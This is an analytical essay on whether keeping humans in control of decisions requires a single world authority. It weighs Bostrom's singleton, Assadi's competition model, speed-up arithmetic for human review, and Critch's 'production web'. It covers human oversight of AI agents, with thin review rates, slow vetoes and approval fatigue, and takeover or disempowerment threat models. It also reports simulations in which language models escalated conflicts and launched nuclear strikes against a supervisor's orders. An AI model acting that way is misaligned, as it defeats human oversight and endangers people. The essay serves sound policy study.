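# Whether keeping biological beings in charge requires a single world authority

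## The claim, its terms and how to test it

Biological control means that evolved, living beings make the decisions that set a civilization's course, or can overturn them. Humans have always had this control on Earth because nothing else could make those decisions. Machines that think much faster than a brain could make them too, and a group that still waited for people to read, argue and sign would then lose some speed, output or military strength relative to a group that did not. This is the efficiency loss from biological control. Philosophers, writers on AI strategy and astronomers interested in extraterrestrial civilizations have had reason to ask whether any group could keep accepting it.

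One view is that only a singleton could keep biological beings in charge. A singleton is a civilization with one decision-making agency at the top and no rival able to challenge it.

Premise 1: Keeping living beings in charge costs speed, output or military strength, and the cost does not shrink to nothing as machines improve.

Premise 2: In a divided civilization, one with several independent powers and no authority above them, any power that keeps biological beings in charge falls behind rivals that automate further. Eventually it either automates too or comes under their control.

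Premise 3: Only a singleton can end that competition.

Conclusion: Only a singleton can keep biological beings in charge for good.

A power defects when it moves to fuller automation while the others hold back. It may do so only from fear of falling behind, so the argument does not depend on hostile machines or on anyone who wants to give up control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how people might gradually and voluntarily hand influence to AI systems more competent than they are, and adds that competition might drive this automation whether or not it leaves people better off in the long run. In what is probably the most alarming case, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) forecasts that a race would be likely to encourage the automation of decisions about nuclear weapons. These forecasts make the premise about competition plausible, but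 they don't establish how strong the pressure is or whether anything short of a singleton could withstand it.

The conclusion is only that a singleton is necessary for keeping biological beings in charge, not that it is sufficient. A singleton that handed every decision to machines would therefore not refute the argument. A divided civilization would refute it if biological beings stayed in charge indefinitely even though machines could make decisions faster. The world of 2026 is divided and humans hold its highest offices, but it has not faced that test for long enough to count.

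### What counts as a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and applied it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats this definition almost word for word.

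A singleton could take very different forms. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, if the machine were powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom adds the "transcending upload", a biological mind that is copied into a computer, enhanced until it is superintelligent, and then comes to dominate the world. Other forms have no ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count the values, together with everyone who holds them, as the agency. A singleton could also arise from the spread of a moral code whose followers give preferential treatment to one another. Once enough people followed the code and could check on each other, self-interest would lead the rest to join. A singleton need not be uniform inside. It could contain any number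 of agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, or it could do no more than guarantee security, so unobtrusively that its inhabitants hardly noticed it.

A world government is therefore only one possible kind of singleton, and some world governments would not qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilization lay within reach. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. In *Gaia as Solaris*, Janković, Katić and Ćirković (2022) imagine a planet whose living things are so tightly integrated that the biosphere acts as one organism, and they liken this to Bostrom's singleton. The planet comes from a novel by Stanisław Lem, so it is a weak basis for argument, but it would be a case of biological control without a state.

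This broad definition creates a problem for the claim. If every arrangement that reliably stops competition is a singleton, Premise 3 is true by definition and uninformative. Bostrom comes close to this when he says the essential property of all singletons is the ability to solve global coordination problems. Requiring a singleton to have the power to prevent threats to its own supremacy avoids the problem. No agency has that power under a treaty that each state could leave and then rearm, even if every state complies. If such a treaty is firm enough to stop practices that would give any party an advantage, it is strong multilateral coordination. A moral code that nobody could abandon without ruin is a singleton. Some arrangements will be borderline cases between the two categories.

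Bostrom wants one word for such different things because of what they could all do. He lists four coordination problems that a singleton could solve:

- dangerous arms races, which could end in enormous destruction or extinction and which are costly even when no war follows;
- a race to colonize space that would burn up the "cosmic commons", an outcome that a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts in the absence of a singleton;
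- extreme inequality, in which one state, elite or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to take enormous resources;
- evolutionary pathways that lead to radically dystopian outcomes, which a singleton could avert by deliberately changing the traits that selection favours.

Keeping living beings in charge is not on the list. It fits best under evolutionary pathways, and it is also an arms-race problem where armies automate their command. Bostrom writes only that these problems "may be unsolvable" in a world with many independent agencies at the top, whereas Premise 3 requires that they are unsolvable. He also holds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, so someone could accept the whole argument and still not want one.

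### Deciding, values and work

Talk of "humans in charge" runs together three things: who decides, whose values the decisions serve, and who does the work.

Biological control is intact if machines run every factory, laboratory and patrol while an elected council of humans sets their aims and can reverse what they do. It is lost if a friendly superintelligent machine governs exactly as humans would wish but no human can overrule it, even though human values then prevail, perhaps more fully than they ever have. A human dictator of the world would preserve biological control, though almost nobody else's values would count. Rule by a transcending upload would end it, however human the upload's values remained, because the upload is no longer a living being, though it may keep the memories and personality of the person it came from.

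The claim is about who makes decisions, but much of its appeal probably comes from worries about human welfare and jobs. Someone who fears that machines will neglect human welfare has a reason to want machines with the right values, which is different from a reason to want living rulers. As for jobs, a single world authority could keep biological beings fully in control and still leave everyone unemployed.

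The power to overturn a decision also has to be usable in practice. An official who has only four seconds to veto a proposal, or who cannot follow the reasoning behind it, has no real control over the decision. A civilization could therefore reach full automation, where machines make all decisions and no biological being can overrule them, while keeping all its human offices and the same constitution.

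These distinctions matter less for some other questions. In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, Ćirković and Bradbury ask where in the Milky Way an advanced civilization could compute most efficiently, and suggest the cold outer disk. For that question, they see no great importance in whether such civilizations are best described as "being computers" or "having computers". The difference is crucial for biological control, because a civilization that has computers may still contain people who can overrule them.

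### The Intelligence Principle and its exception

Ćirković and Bradbury take their picture of such civilizations from the historian of science Steven Dick. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Dick (2003) proposed the Intelligence Principle, which holds that the drive to preserve and increase knowledge and intelligence is the main force in cultural evolution, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be ...". He argues on Darwinian grounds that intelligence brings an advantage and that a society that passes up the chance to increase it does so "at its own peril". AI is among the forces that might displace such a society. Dick infers that a civilization that lasts more than about a thousand years into its computer age will almost certainly have become postbiological, and that only one technological civilization in a million is still biological. He concedes that no accepted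 theory of cultural evolution supports this, and instead adopts the principle and extrapolates from current trends.

A durable singleton would be an exception, because the peril in Dick's reasoning comes from competitors and a singleton has none within reach. It could forgo an improvement, or make it but keep it away from the highest decisions, without being overtaken. Bostrom (2009) shows how demanding this is in *The Future of Humanity*, where he considers whether humanity might deliberately halt technological development. The halt would have to be "global and permanent", with no country or underground movement continuing the research, and the policy would have to last for tens of thousands of years and beyond. Bostrom isn't discussing singletons in that passage, but a body that met those conditions would be very close to one. Keeping biological beings in control would require somewhat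 less, since a civilization can acquire a capability and decline to use it, a possibility Bostrom also allows.

Having no rivals would permit the exception but not guarantee it. In *Against the Empire*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2008) suggests that the Intelligence Principle could replace the drives to spread and reproduce as a guide for societies that have left biological competition behind. If he is right, a singleton might choose to keep improving its machines and deferring to them even without rivals.

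### Three ways to stop the competition

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023) offers a more general model of what competition can do and what might prevent it. The paper examines an *evolutionary future*, in which competition between actors pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Its historical example is agriculture. Farming produced more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land. After thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they displaced. Nobody chose this outcome or could have prevented it with Stone Age technology.

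In Assadi's model, any of three conditions could, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that people do not want but that bring an economic or military advantage. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same by agreement. For example, in the 1970s fishers in Alanya, Turkey, assigned numbered fishing spots by lot, moved one spot along each day, and policed the scheme themselves. A strong defensive advantage would let a weaker group ignore the competition, because it could hold its territory and way of life against stronger rivals. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese in the Indian Ocean, were in that position until ships could reach them.

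Assadi defines world government more narrowly than Bostrom defines a singleton. Assadi takes Max Weber's definition of the state, the holder of a monopoly on legitimate force, and extends it to all of human civilization. Bostrom would call a worldwide convergence of values a singleton, but Assadi treats it as something that would make multilateral coordination easier. Assadi admits that the boundary is fuzzy, and cannot say whether the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, was one state or many.

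The model yields an inequality. Suppose that an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing. Then its probability cannot be lower than the probability that all three are missing. Let E stand for an evolutionary future, G for a world government, M for strong multilateral coordination and D for a strong defensive advantage, and read the vertical bar as "given that":

P(E) ≥ P(no G) × P(no M | no G) × P(no D | no G and no M)

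The calculation multiplies three probabilities: that there is no world government, that strong multilateral coordination is also missing if there is no world government, and that no strong defensive advantage exists if the world has neither a government nor such coordination. The second and third probabilities are conditional because the conditions may well depend on one another. For example, powers that have failed to unite may also be bad at keeping treaties.

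The product is a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. The true probability may be higher, because a world government makes it possible to avoid such a future but doesn't ensure that anyone will. The product also assumes that civilization survives long enough, so Assadi multiplies it by the probability that neither extinction nor a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI comes first. Assadi doesn't recommend values for the factors, and any values are of little use until someone has examined each condition separately. But anyone who dismisses evolutionary futures must be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold, because the product is close to zero only if at least one factor is.

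In the model, agreements between rivals and strong defences can each stop the competition without a singleton, which counts against Premise 3. The claim can be true only if neither would protect biological control.

### Where the model and the claim part

Assadi's inequality does not put a floor on the probability that living beings lose control, because humanity can choose a future in which they no longer have it. Assadi describes a civilization in which AI systems do most of the useful work, make the most important decisions and enforce the laws. He counts this as a future humanity chose, provided that some group of humans at one point decided what goals to give the machines. If nobody could overrule the machines afterwards, that civilization has chosen full automation. The essay *On the emergence of history's reins* uses "Choice Transition" to mean the passage to a world in which deliberate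 steering, instead of blind forces such as arms races, governs which new forces take hold. The essay also allows that AI systems may end up doing the steering, with or without human consent. It holds that the transition needs no single chooser, since many people with different preferences could manage it if they foresaw problems well enough and coordinated to avoid them.

The reverse mismatch also occurs. The spread of farming was entirely an evolutionary change, even though humans made every decision in it.

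The other gap is that Assadi's three conditions are ways of protecting something that competition would otherwise eliminate, and biological control may not need protection if it is only a slight competitive disadvantage. A power might reserve a handful of large decisions each year for its citizens, on war, the constitution and the aims of its machines, and automate everything else. A rival that automated those decisions too would gain something, though perhaps too little to matter. Living beings could then still hold the highest decisions even if all three conditions were absent and competition pushed the world in directions that nobody wanted.

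### The order of the test

The first thing to test is how much efficiency a power loses by keeping biological beings in charge, because the argument for a single world authority fails if the loss is trivial. If the loss is substantial, its effect depends on how severe the competition is. A small handicap might lead to defeat, or a rich and secure society might bear it for ages. Two further questions become urgent only if the competition is severe. The first is whether one power could compete or hold out without replacing its living decision-makers. If it couldn't, the second is whether independent powers could bind one another to keep theirs. If either would work, the claim is false.

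If neither would, the prospects of a singleton matter most. The truth of the claim would be bad news if no singleton is likely to form, or if one would soon break up or pass to rulers who preferred full automation. The whole test must also be repeated for a civilization that spreads over many stars, because on Bostrom's definition there is no singleton if even one independent colony is within reach.

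## Measuring what slow decision-makers cost

A person needs seconds to read a sentence and minutes, at best, to weigh a proposal, and better machines will not change that. How much efficiency is lost as a result depends on the job that living beings keep, so any estimate has to start there. A ruler who signs every purchase order holds up an economy far more than one who sets its aims once a year, even if both think at the same speed.

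### What people are there to do

People can approve each action before it happens. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software over many steps, work this way when they ask permission before running a command. People can instead watch the machines and let them act unless someone vetoes an action. Or people can set goals and review results, and leave everything in between to machines.

AI companies have begun to measure how far they have moved along this path. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of six automation levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of a task under close human direction. At "AI leads", they complete most of it from a general request while humans supervise, correct and approve. The paper also distinguishes between doing the work, reviewing it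 and making the decisions, which include choosing a direction and authorizing steps whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse. This distinction is more useful here than the scale, because whether biological beings stay in charge depends on who makes the decisions, not on who does the work.

### The arithmetic of waiting

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share, so that the rest sets a ceiling. The same reasoning applies to an organization in which machines do most of the work and wait for people to do the remainder. Let h be the share of the original working time that stays with biological deciders, and k the factor by which machines speed up everything else. Then:

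speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose a project used to take people 1,000 hours, and machines work 100 times faster than people. If people keep 5% of the work, they spend 50 hours on it, and the machines do the other 950 hours of work in 9.5 hours. The project takes 59.5 hours, so it finishes about 17 times faster than before. If people keep only 0.1%, they need one hour and the machines need about ten, so the project finishes about 91 times faster.

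A rival with no people in the process would finish in ten hours. It would be 1 + h(k − 1) times as fast as a group that keeps people, which is about six times as fast in the 5% case but only 10% faster in the 0.1% case. The table's values of h for each role are illustrative, and real values would vary greatly between kinds of work.

| Role that people keep | h | Speed-up at k = 100 | Fully automated rival's speed relative to the group, k = 100 | The same, k = 10,000 |
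|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | 20% | 4.8 times | 21 times | about 2,000 times |
| Watching with a veto, with frequent stops | 5% | 17 times | 6 times | about 500 times |
| Setting goals and reviewing results | 0.1% | 91 times | 1.1 times | 11 times |

The slowdown depends more on how large a role people have than on how slowly they think. If training or drugs let people decide twice as fast, h in the 5% case would fall to 2.5%, and the speed-up would rise from 17 to about 29 times. Reducing their role to 0.1% would raise it to 91 times without any change in how fast they think. To get the same speed-up while keeping the 5% role, people would have to decide fifty times as fast.

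The last column is less reassuring. If people's role stays fixed while machines get faster, the rival's lead grows almost in proportion to k. To hold that lead to 10% when machines are 10,000 times faster, people could keep only about 36 seconds of the 1,000-hour project, hardly enough to read a summary of it. Premise 1 of the argument for a singleton, that the disadvantage of keeping people in charge does not shrink to nothing as machines improve, is therefore right for any fixed role that the machines have to wait for. A group can keep shrinking the role, but at some point people would no longer have a usable power to overturn anything.

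The weak point is the assumption that machines have to wait. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a work on AI in chip design, applies the formula to a tool that makes a fifth of the job 20 times faster, which makes the whole job only 1.235 times faster. But it also warns that real workflows are not serial. How long they take depends on the longest chain of dependent tasks, competition for resources and when people are available. If machines can do other work while people deliberate, the deliberation may cause little delay.

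*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models human effort with a formula of the same form as Amdahl's, cites Gustafson's law as a counterpoint, since extra capacity can be used to solve more problems in the same time instead of solving one faster. A government might tolerate a month's delay on each project if it could run a thousand at once. This helps only if the number of human decisions doesn't grow with the number of projects, as when one decision about aims covers them all and they don't each need a signature.

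Economists would add that more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research output when computing power is unlimited. The ceiling is L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), where L is human labour, α is the share of tasks that machines can do, and σ is a number below one for how easily tasks substitute for each other. If people do only 5% of tasks and no substitution is possible (σ = 0), output can reach 20 times what the same people could produce alone, which is the same ceiling that Amdahl's law gives. If σ is 0.5, it can reach 400 times. People remain a bottleneck in both cases, but how severe a bottleneck depends on σ, which would be very hard to measure for something like government or war.

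### How much people hold up work now

The best-documented workplace is Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its report *When AI builds itself* says that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it is a count of lines, not a measure of their quality. As the volume grew, human code review became "a new bottleneck", which the company connects with Amdahl's law. By November, Claude's share of merged code had passed 90%.

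Pistillo and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure: Claude's working sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. An infinitely fast Claude would therefore shorten a single session by only a fifth, while ending the waits would make it five times as fast. The company as a whole probably loses less than this suggests, because an engineer who runs ten sessions at once will leave most of them idle most of the time and may lose nothing by it.

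Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work had reached "AI collaborates" or higher. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and machines carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. No category had reached full autonomy. The figures come from one company, which used its own product to assign the levels, and an automation level is not a share of working time, so they give no direct value for h. They do show that the human role can change quickly, since a quarter of the work moved to a higher level in six months.

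AI has so far increased the output of individual researchers much more than the overall pace of research. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. Yet according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report did not estimate that AI had even doubled the speed of its research. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold acceleration of labour yields about a twofold acceleration of AI progress. By November the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier rate, probably with help from AI inside the company. Human decisions are only one constraint on research, since experiments also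 need computing power, which faster researchers still have to wait for.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites an estimate, from an earlier study of Google, that developers at large organizations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours reviewing one another's code. If machines did all the other work instantly and people kept reviewing as carefully as before, output could rise only seven to ten times, because developers would then be spending all their time on review. Monperrus concludes that compulsory human review has no future for routine changes, but he would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and cases where the law requires a named person to answer for the result.

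How much work humans need to check depends on how reliable the result has to be. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this for one job, auditing hospital records. A typical case involves determining whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen AI systems each answered 750 such cases and stated their confidence in every answer. Answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the statistical lower bound on its reliability, with human help included, reached the target.

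At a target of 76%, fourteen of the sixteen systems qualified with between 21% and 68% of cases going to a human. Another qualified only by sending every case to a human, and one failed. Accuracy alone was a poor predictor of how much human review a system needed. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of cases, but GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% and Sonnet 5 of only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better sign of when it was wrong. Better confidence estimates therefore reduce the human work needed to keep control, even when accuracy is no higher.

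At a reliability target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases. Much of this comes from the study's set-up. Chatrath and colleagues did not use real clinicians, but assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. They also chose thresholds with a five-point safety margin, so a target of 85% meant aiming for 90%, which was possible only if nearly every case was reviewed. The sixteen systems also did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

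The value of h depends on how long each review takes as well as on the share of cases reviewed. If the clinician repeats the whole audit, reviewing 29.6% of cases takes about 29.6% of the original time, and the overall speed-up is 3.3 times even with machines 100 times faster. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the audit, h falls to about 3% and the speed-up is about 25 times.

### What the checks are worth

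People slow decisions down but also catch mistakes, so a measure of what a group loses by keeping them must count both effects. Under the assumptions of the hospital study, review raises Sonnet 5's reliability from about 73% to about 86%. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues more generally that delay is only one factor in the value of a piece of work, and that some delay is worth accepting on complex tasks if it makes success much more likely. Where mistakes are expensive, a group may currently lose nothing by keeping people in the process.

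Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The errors typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An attentive reader of the record, human or not, could have stopped many of these failures. This is a good argument for an independent check, but it supports biological control only as long as people are the best independent checkers available.

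The most famous case of a human checking an automated warning took place on 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, was on duty at the command centre for the early-warning satellites when the computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov's deliberation took minutes and may have averted a nuclear war.

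The Petrov case shows that one human check can be worth more than all the speed lost to it. It is weaker evidence that human checks are reliable, since people remember him because he was right. He did not control the Soviet missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. His judgement helped because it did not depend wholly on the satellites, and a well-designed machine might have reached the same judgement from the same two facts.

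Machines have not yet been shown to merit that trust. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews simulations in which language models played national leaders. In a 2024 experiment, all five models tested escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In a 2025 experiment with twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Those models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results provide little evidence about how long a human would remain the safer choice.

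Elsewhere the human advantage is already narrowing. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had sent a session in a poor direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and had another Claude judge whose next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. But these moments were picked because the human had gone wrong, and in 127 others where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of simulated workdays, people scored about 39% alone and 60% with an AI assistant. In a second study, 33 people used the assistant on tasks that were easy, middling and hard for the models, and trailed the best models on all three. That study measured people doing the work, though, and someone who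 does a job less well than a machine may still notice some of the machine's errors.

Such a person stops being useful once the machine makes few enough errors. Suppose reviewers catch half of a machine's errors but wrongly overturn 1% of its correct decisions. If the machine is wrong 20% of the time, then in every 100 decisions review removes ten errors and adds fewer than one. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, the two effects roughly cancel out. If it is wrong once in a thousand decisions, review adds about twenty errors for each one it removes, so the group decides more slowly and gets worse results.

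This changes when some errors are much worse than others. If letting a bad decision through does a thousand times as much harm as blocking a good one, the same clumsy reviewers remain worth having until the machine errs less than once in 50,000 decisions. Human checks should therefore keep their value longest on rare decisions that could be catastrophic. Those checks also add the least delay overall, because there are so few of them.

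The reviewers may not stay as good as this assumes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, gather evidence that people who supervise automated systems gradually lose the skills and awareness that supervision needs. The more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. To keep its checks catching errors, a group would have to budget for practice as well as waiting time, and an estimate based on Amdahl's law alone leaves out the practice.

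### Where estimates go wrong

Counting signatures as control is the easiest way to make biological control look as if it causes little delay. A person who approves whatever a machine proposes takes almost no time, so h is close to zero, but that person also exercises almost no control. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Monperrus expects the same of code review, since machine-written code usually looks right and careful scrutiny is exhausting.

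The volume of work at AI companies makes this a practical problem. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that human reviewers see less than 0.01% of what the agents do. People still set the company's research direction and make the major decisions about training and release, so the low review rate alone does not mean that the company has lost control. But with so little reviewed, it would be a mistake to use 0.01% as h and conclude that close supervision causes almost no delay.

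Speed matters as well as volume. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but two and a half hours passed before the run was stopped. People have little control over a system that acts in seconds if their veto takes hours to use.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a test of whether human review gives people control or is only a formality. A company would plant flawed proposals among the real ones and count how many its staff overrule. American airport security already does something similar by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. AI companies have begun to test their automated monitors this way, but none has published such a test of its human reviewers. Until they do, nobody can say how much of the human time in these figures gives people any control.

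An estimate can also be wrong because it treats one kind of work as typical of all work. Most of the evidence comes from software, and Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call software engineering "somewhat the exception rather than the rule". A program either passes its tests or fails them, so errors surface quickly and machines can learn from them. In law, a qualified person has to judge whether the work is sound, and a long-term plan has no known right answer to check it against. Some software work is also hard to check automatically. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines human reviews of the instruction files that steer coding agents, where no test can grade a change and review is the main safeguard. When work is hard to check automatically, human time is likely to make up a larger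 share of it and to improve the result more.

For the economy as a whole, the bias may run the other way. Anthropic notes that greater intelligence does not let anyone learn what a drug does over decades of use without waiting, or hold an election sooner than a constitution allows. Suppose that 10% of the original working time goes on physical processes that nobody can hurry, such as growing crops or curing concrete. If machines do the rest 100 times faster, full automation gives a speed-up of about 9.2 times. If one group leaves people to do work that took another 5% of the original time, its speed-up is about 6.3 times. Its fully automated rival is then about 45% faster, compared with six times as fast in pure office work. If people keep only 0.1%, the rival's lead falls below 1%, and it stays close to 1% however fast the machines become. Software and defence against cyberattacks involve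 few such physical delays, so less would limit the faster side's lead there.

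## Working out what competition does with the cost

A faster rival can displace a slower group only if its speed gives it more output, more soldiers or better weapons. The most general route is growth. For example, one bloc of countries might keep living beings in its highest decisions while another automates those decisions. Each reinvests part of what it produces, and the automated bloc grows slightly faster. Even if neither attacks the other or changes how it governs itself, living beings direct a smaller share of the world's output every year. This is selection between groups, in which the overall mix changes because some groups grow faster than others.

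### How a gap in growth adds up

If the automated bloc grows faster by g a year, then after t years the ratio of its size to the other bloc's has changed by a factor of e^(gt):

ratio after t years = starting ratio × e^(gt)

Suppose the bloc led by living beings starts with 99% of output, so that the ratio is 1 to 99. The blocs are equal when e^(gt) reaches 99, which takes (ln 99)/g years, or about 4.6/g. That is about 460 years at a gap of one percentage point a year (g = 0.01) and about 46 years at ten points. After the same period again, living beings direct only 1% of output. Starting from 99.9% instead of 99% delays equality by only about 230 years at the smaller gap and 23 at the larger.

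If keeping people in charge means a bloc always produces 10% less than it could, but it still grows as fast as its rival, it keeps its share of output for ever. It keeps losing share only if it grows more slowly. Suppose its growth rate is lower than its rival's by a fraction x. By the time it has fallen from 99% of the two blocs' output to half, its rival has grown by a factor of 99^(1/x). If x is one half, that factor is about 10,000, which would take roughly 300 years at 3% growth a year, or 13 years if the rival's economy doubled annually. If x is 10%, the factor is about 10^20. If x is 1%, it is about 10^200, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so growth would hit physical limits long before the slower bloc fell to half.

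Premise 2, that a power which keeps living beings in charge must fall behind and then automate or submit, therefore requires a large handicap if growth is the only mechanism. The earlier estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Where people kept 5% of the work in an economy with unavoidable physical delays, the automated rival was 45% faster. If growth keeps pace with speed, x is then about 31%, and the blocs are equal once the rival has grown about 2.7 million-fold. Where people kept only 0.1% of the work, the rival was less than 1% faster.

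### From a smaller share to a loss of control

Suppose the two blocs grow at 2% and 3% a year. When the slower one has fallen to half of world output, it is nearly 10,000 times as large as at the start. Its citizens may be richer than anyone alive today, and they still choose their government. New Zealand governs itself with well under 1% of world output. Similarly, Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that showing AI systems might seize vast power does not yet show that humans would be disempowered.

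A shrinking bloc still sets its own course but has less and less say over the course of the whole civilization. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "relative" disempowerment, in which people stay rich but steer a falling share of the economy, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Biological control can end at either stage, or last through the whole of the relative one. At least four things could end it.

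The most obvious threat to the slower-growing bloc is conquest. If an attacker needs three times its victim's output to win, the bloc that began with 99% of output becomes vulnerable after about 570 years if the gap in annual growth is one percentage point, and after about 57 if it is ten. Real wars also depend on terrain, weapons and surprise, so no fixed ratio is reliable. The faster bloc can also gain resources without war by outbidding the slower one for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues expect pressure to divert such resources from human uses if machines can use them more efficiently. But owners can refuse to sell, and a government can forbid sales to foreigners.

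Imitation can start before the ratio changes. Leaders who expect to fall behind in fifty years may defect out of fear and automate now, while their bloc still has 99% of output. Growth rates therefore give them a reason to worry, but we can't use those rates to predict when they will act. Dependence can also come early. A country might keep its elections and courts while buying its chips, medicines and military software from the automated bloc. Its people could then overturn any decision unless the supplier objected strongly enough to cut them off.

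### Farming as a precedent

Farming left early farmers worse nourished than foragers, and its spread involved several of these routes at once. As farmers multiplied, foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming themselves. The evidence for both the spread and the poor health is respectable but indirect. For the spread, Assadi cites a 1991 study in which Robert Sokal and colleagues compared the genes of modern Europeans with the dates when farming reached each region, and found a pattern that migrating farmers would explain. For the poor health, he cites work by Clark Larsen and Patricia Lambert on ancient skeletons.

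Genes can show whose descendants multiplied, but not whether the foragers lost battles, caught the farmers' diseases or married into their villages, so Assadi calls the competitive account "at least a plausible interpretation" of the results. The skeletons are also a biased sample, because a person has to live with an illness for some time before it marks the bones. A healthy-looking skeleton may belong to someone who died quickly.

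If the account is right, farmers could have gone from 1% of a region's population to half of it in 3,000 years by growing only about 0.15 percentage points a year faster than the foragers. Foragers could not have detected such a trend, whereas modern governments publish growth figures every quarter. The precedent is therefore good evidence that competition can override welfare, but weaker evidence that it would do so among powers that can foresee it. Because humans made the decisions on both sides, the precedent is not evidence about whether competition would replace human decision-makers.

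### Firms that need no one

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition between companies might remove people from the economy without anyone intending it. In his scenario, companies that automate their management close deals faster than those that don't. Mostly automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade with one another, and manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything then join them. Critch calls the result a "production web", a set of firms that supply all of one another's needs and so can run with no human input. Human board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely placate them. By the time people are sure, they depend on the web's factories and cannot shut them down. The firms keep producing and use up resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and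 eventually oxygen.

Another AI researcher, Paul Christiano, objected in the comments that the story leaves out where the proceeds go. A firm whose machines served its shareholders would also automate fully, join the web and produce at full efficiency. It would then hand the profits to its shareholders, or spend them on food and water if those ran short. If firms stop using their profits for their shareholders, Christiano argued, somebody's machines were misaligned, meaning not pursuing what their owners wanted, and competition is not the main cause. He thought that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even in the very long run, and that competition was more likely to do harm through war or a scramble for resources in space.

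Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition lowers it. At first, an automated chief executive would regularly check its plans with the board. These meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the executive to stop checking, while wishing that every other board would keep its meetings. On this view, boards lose oversight because they fail to bargain with each other. Critch accepted that supporting humans costs little in the long run, but thought that firms that ignored human values would have a real advantage early on, while automation was spreading fast.

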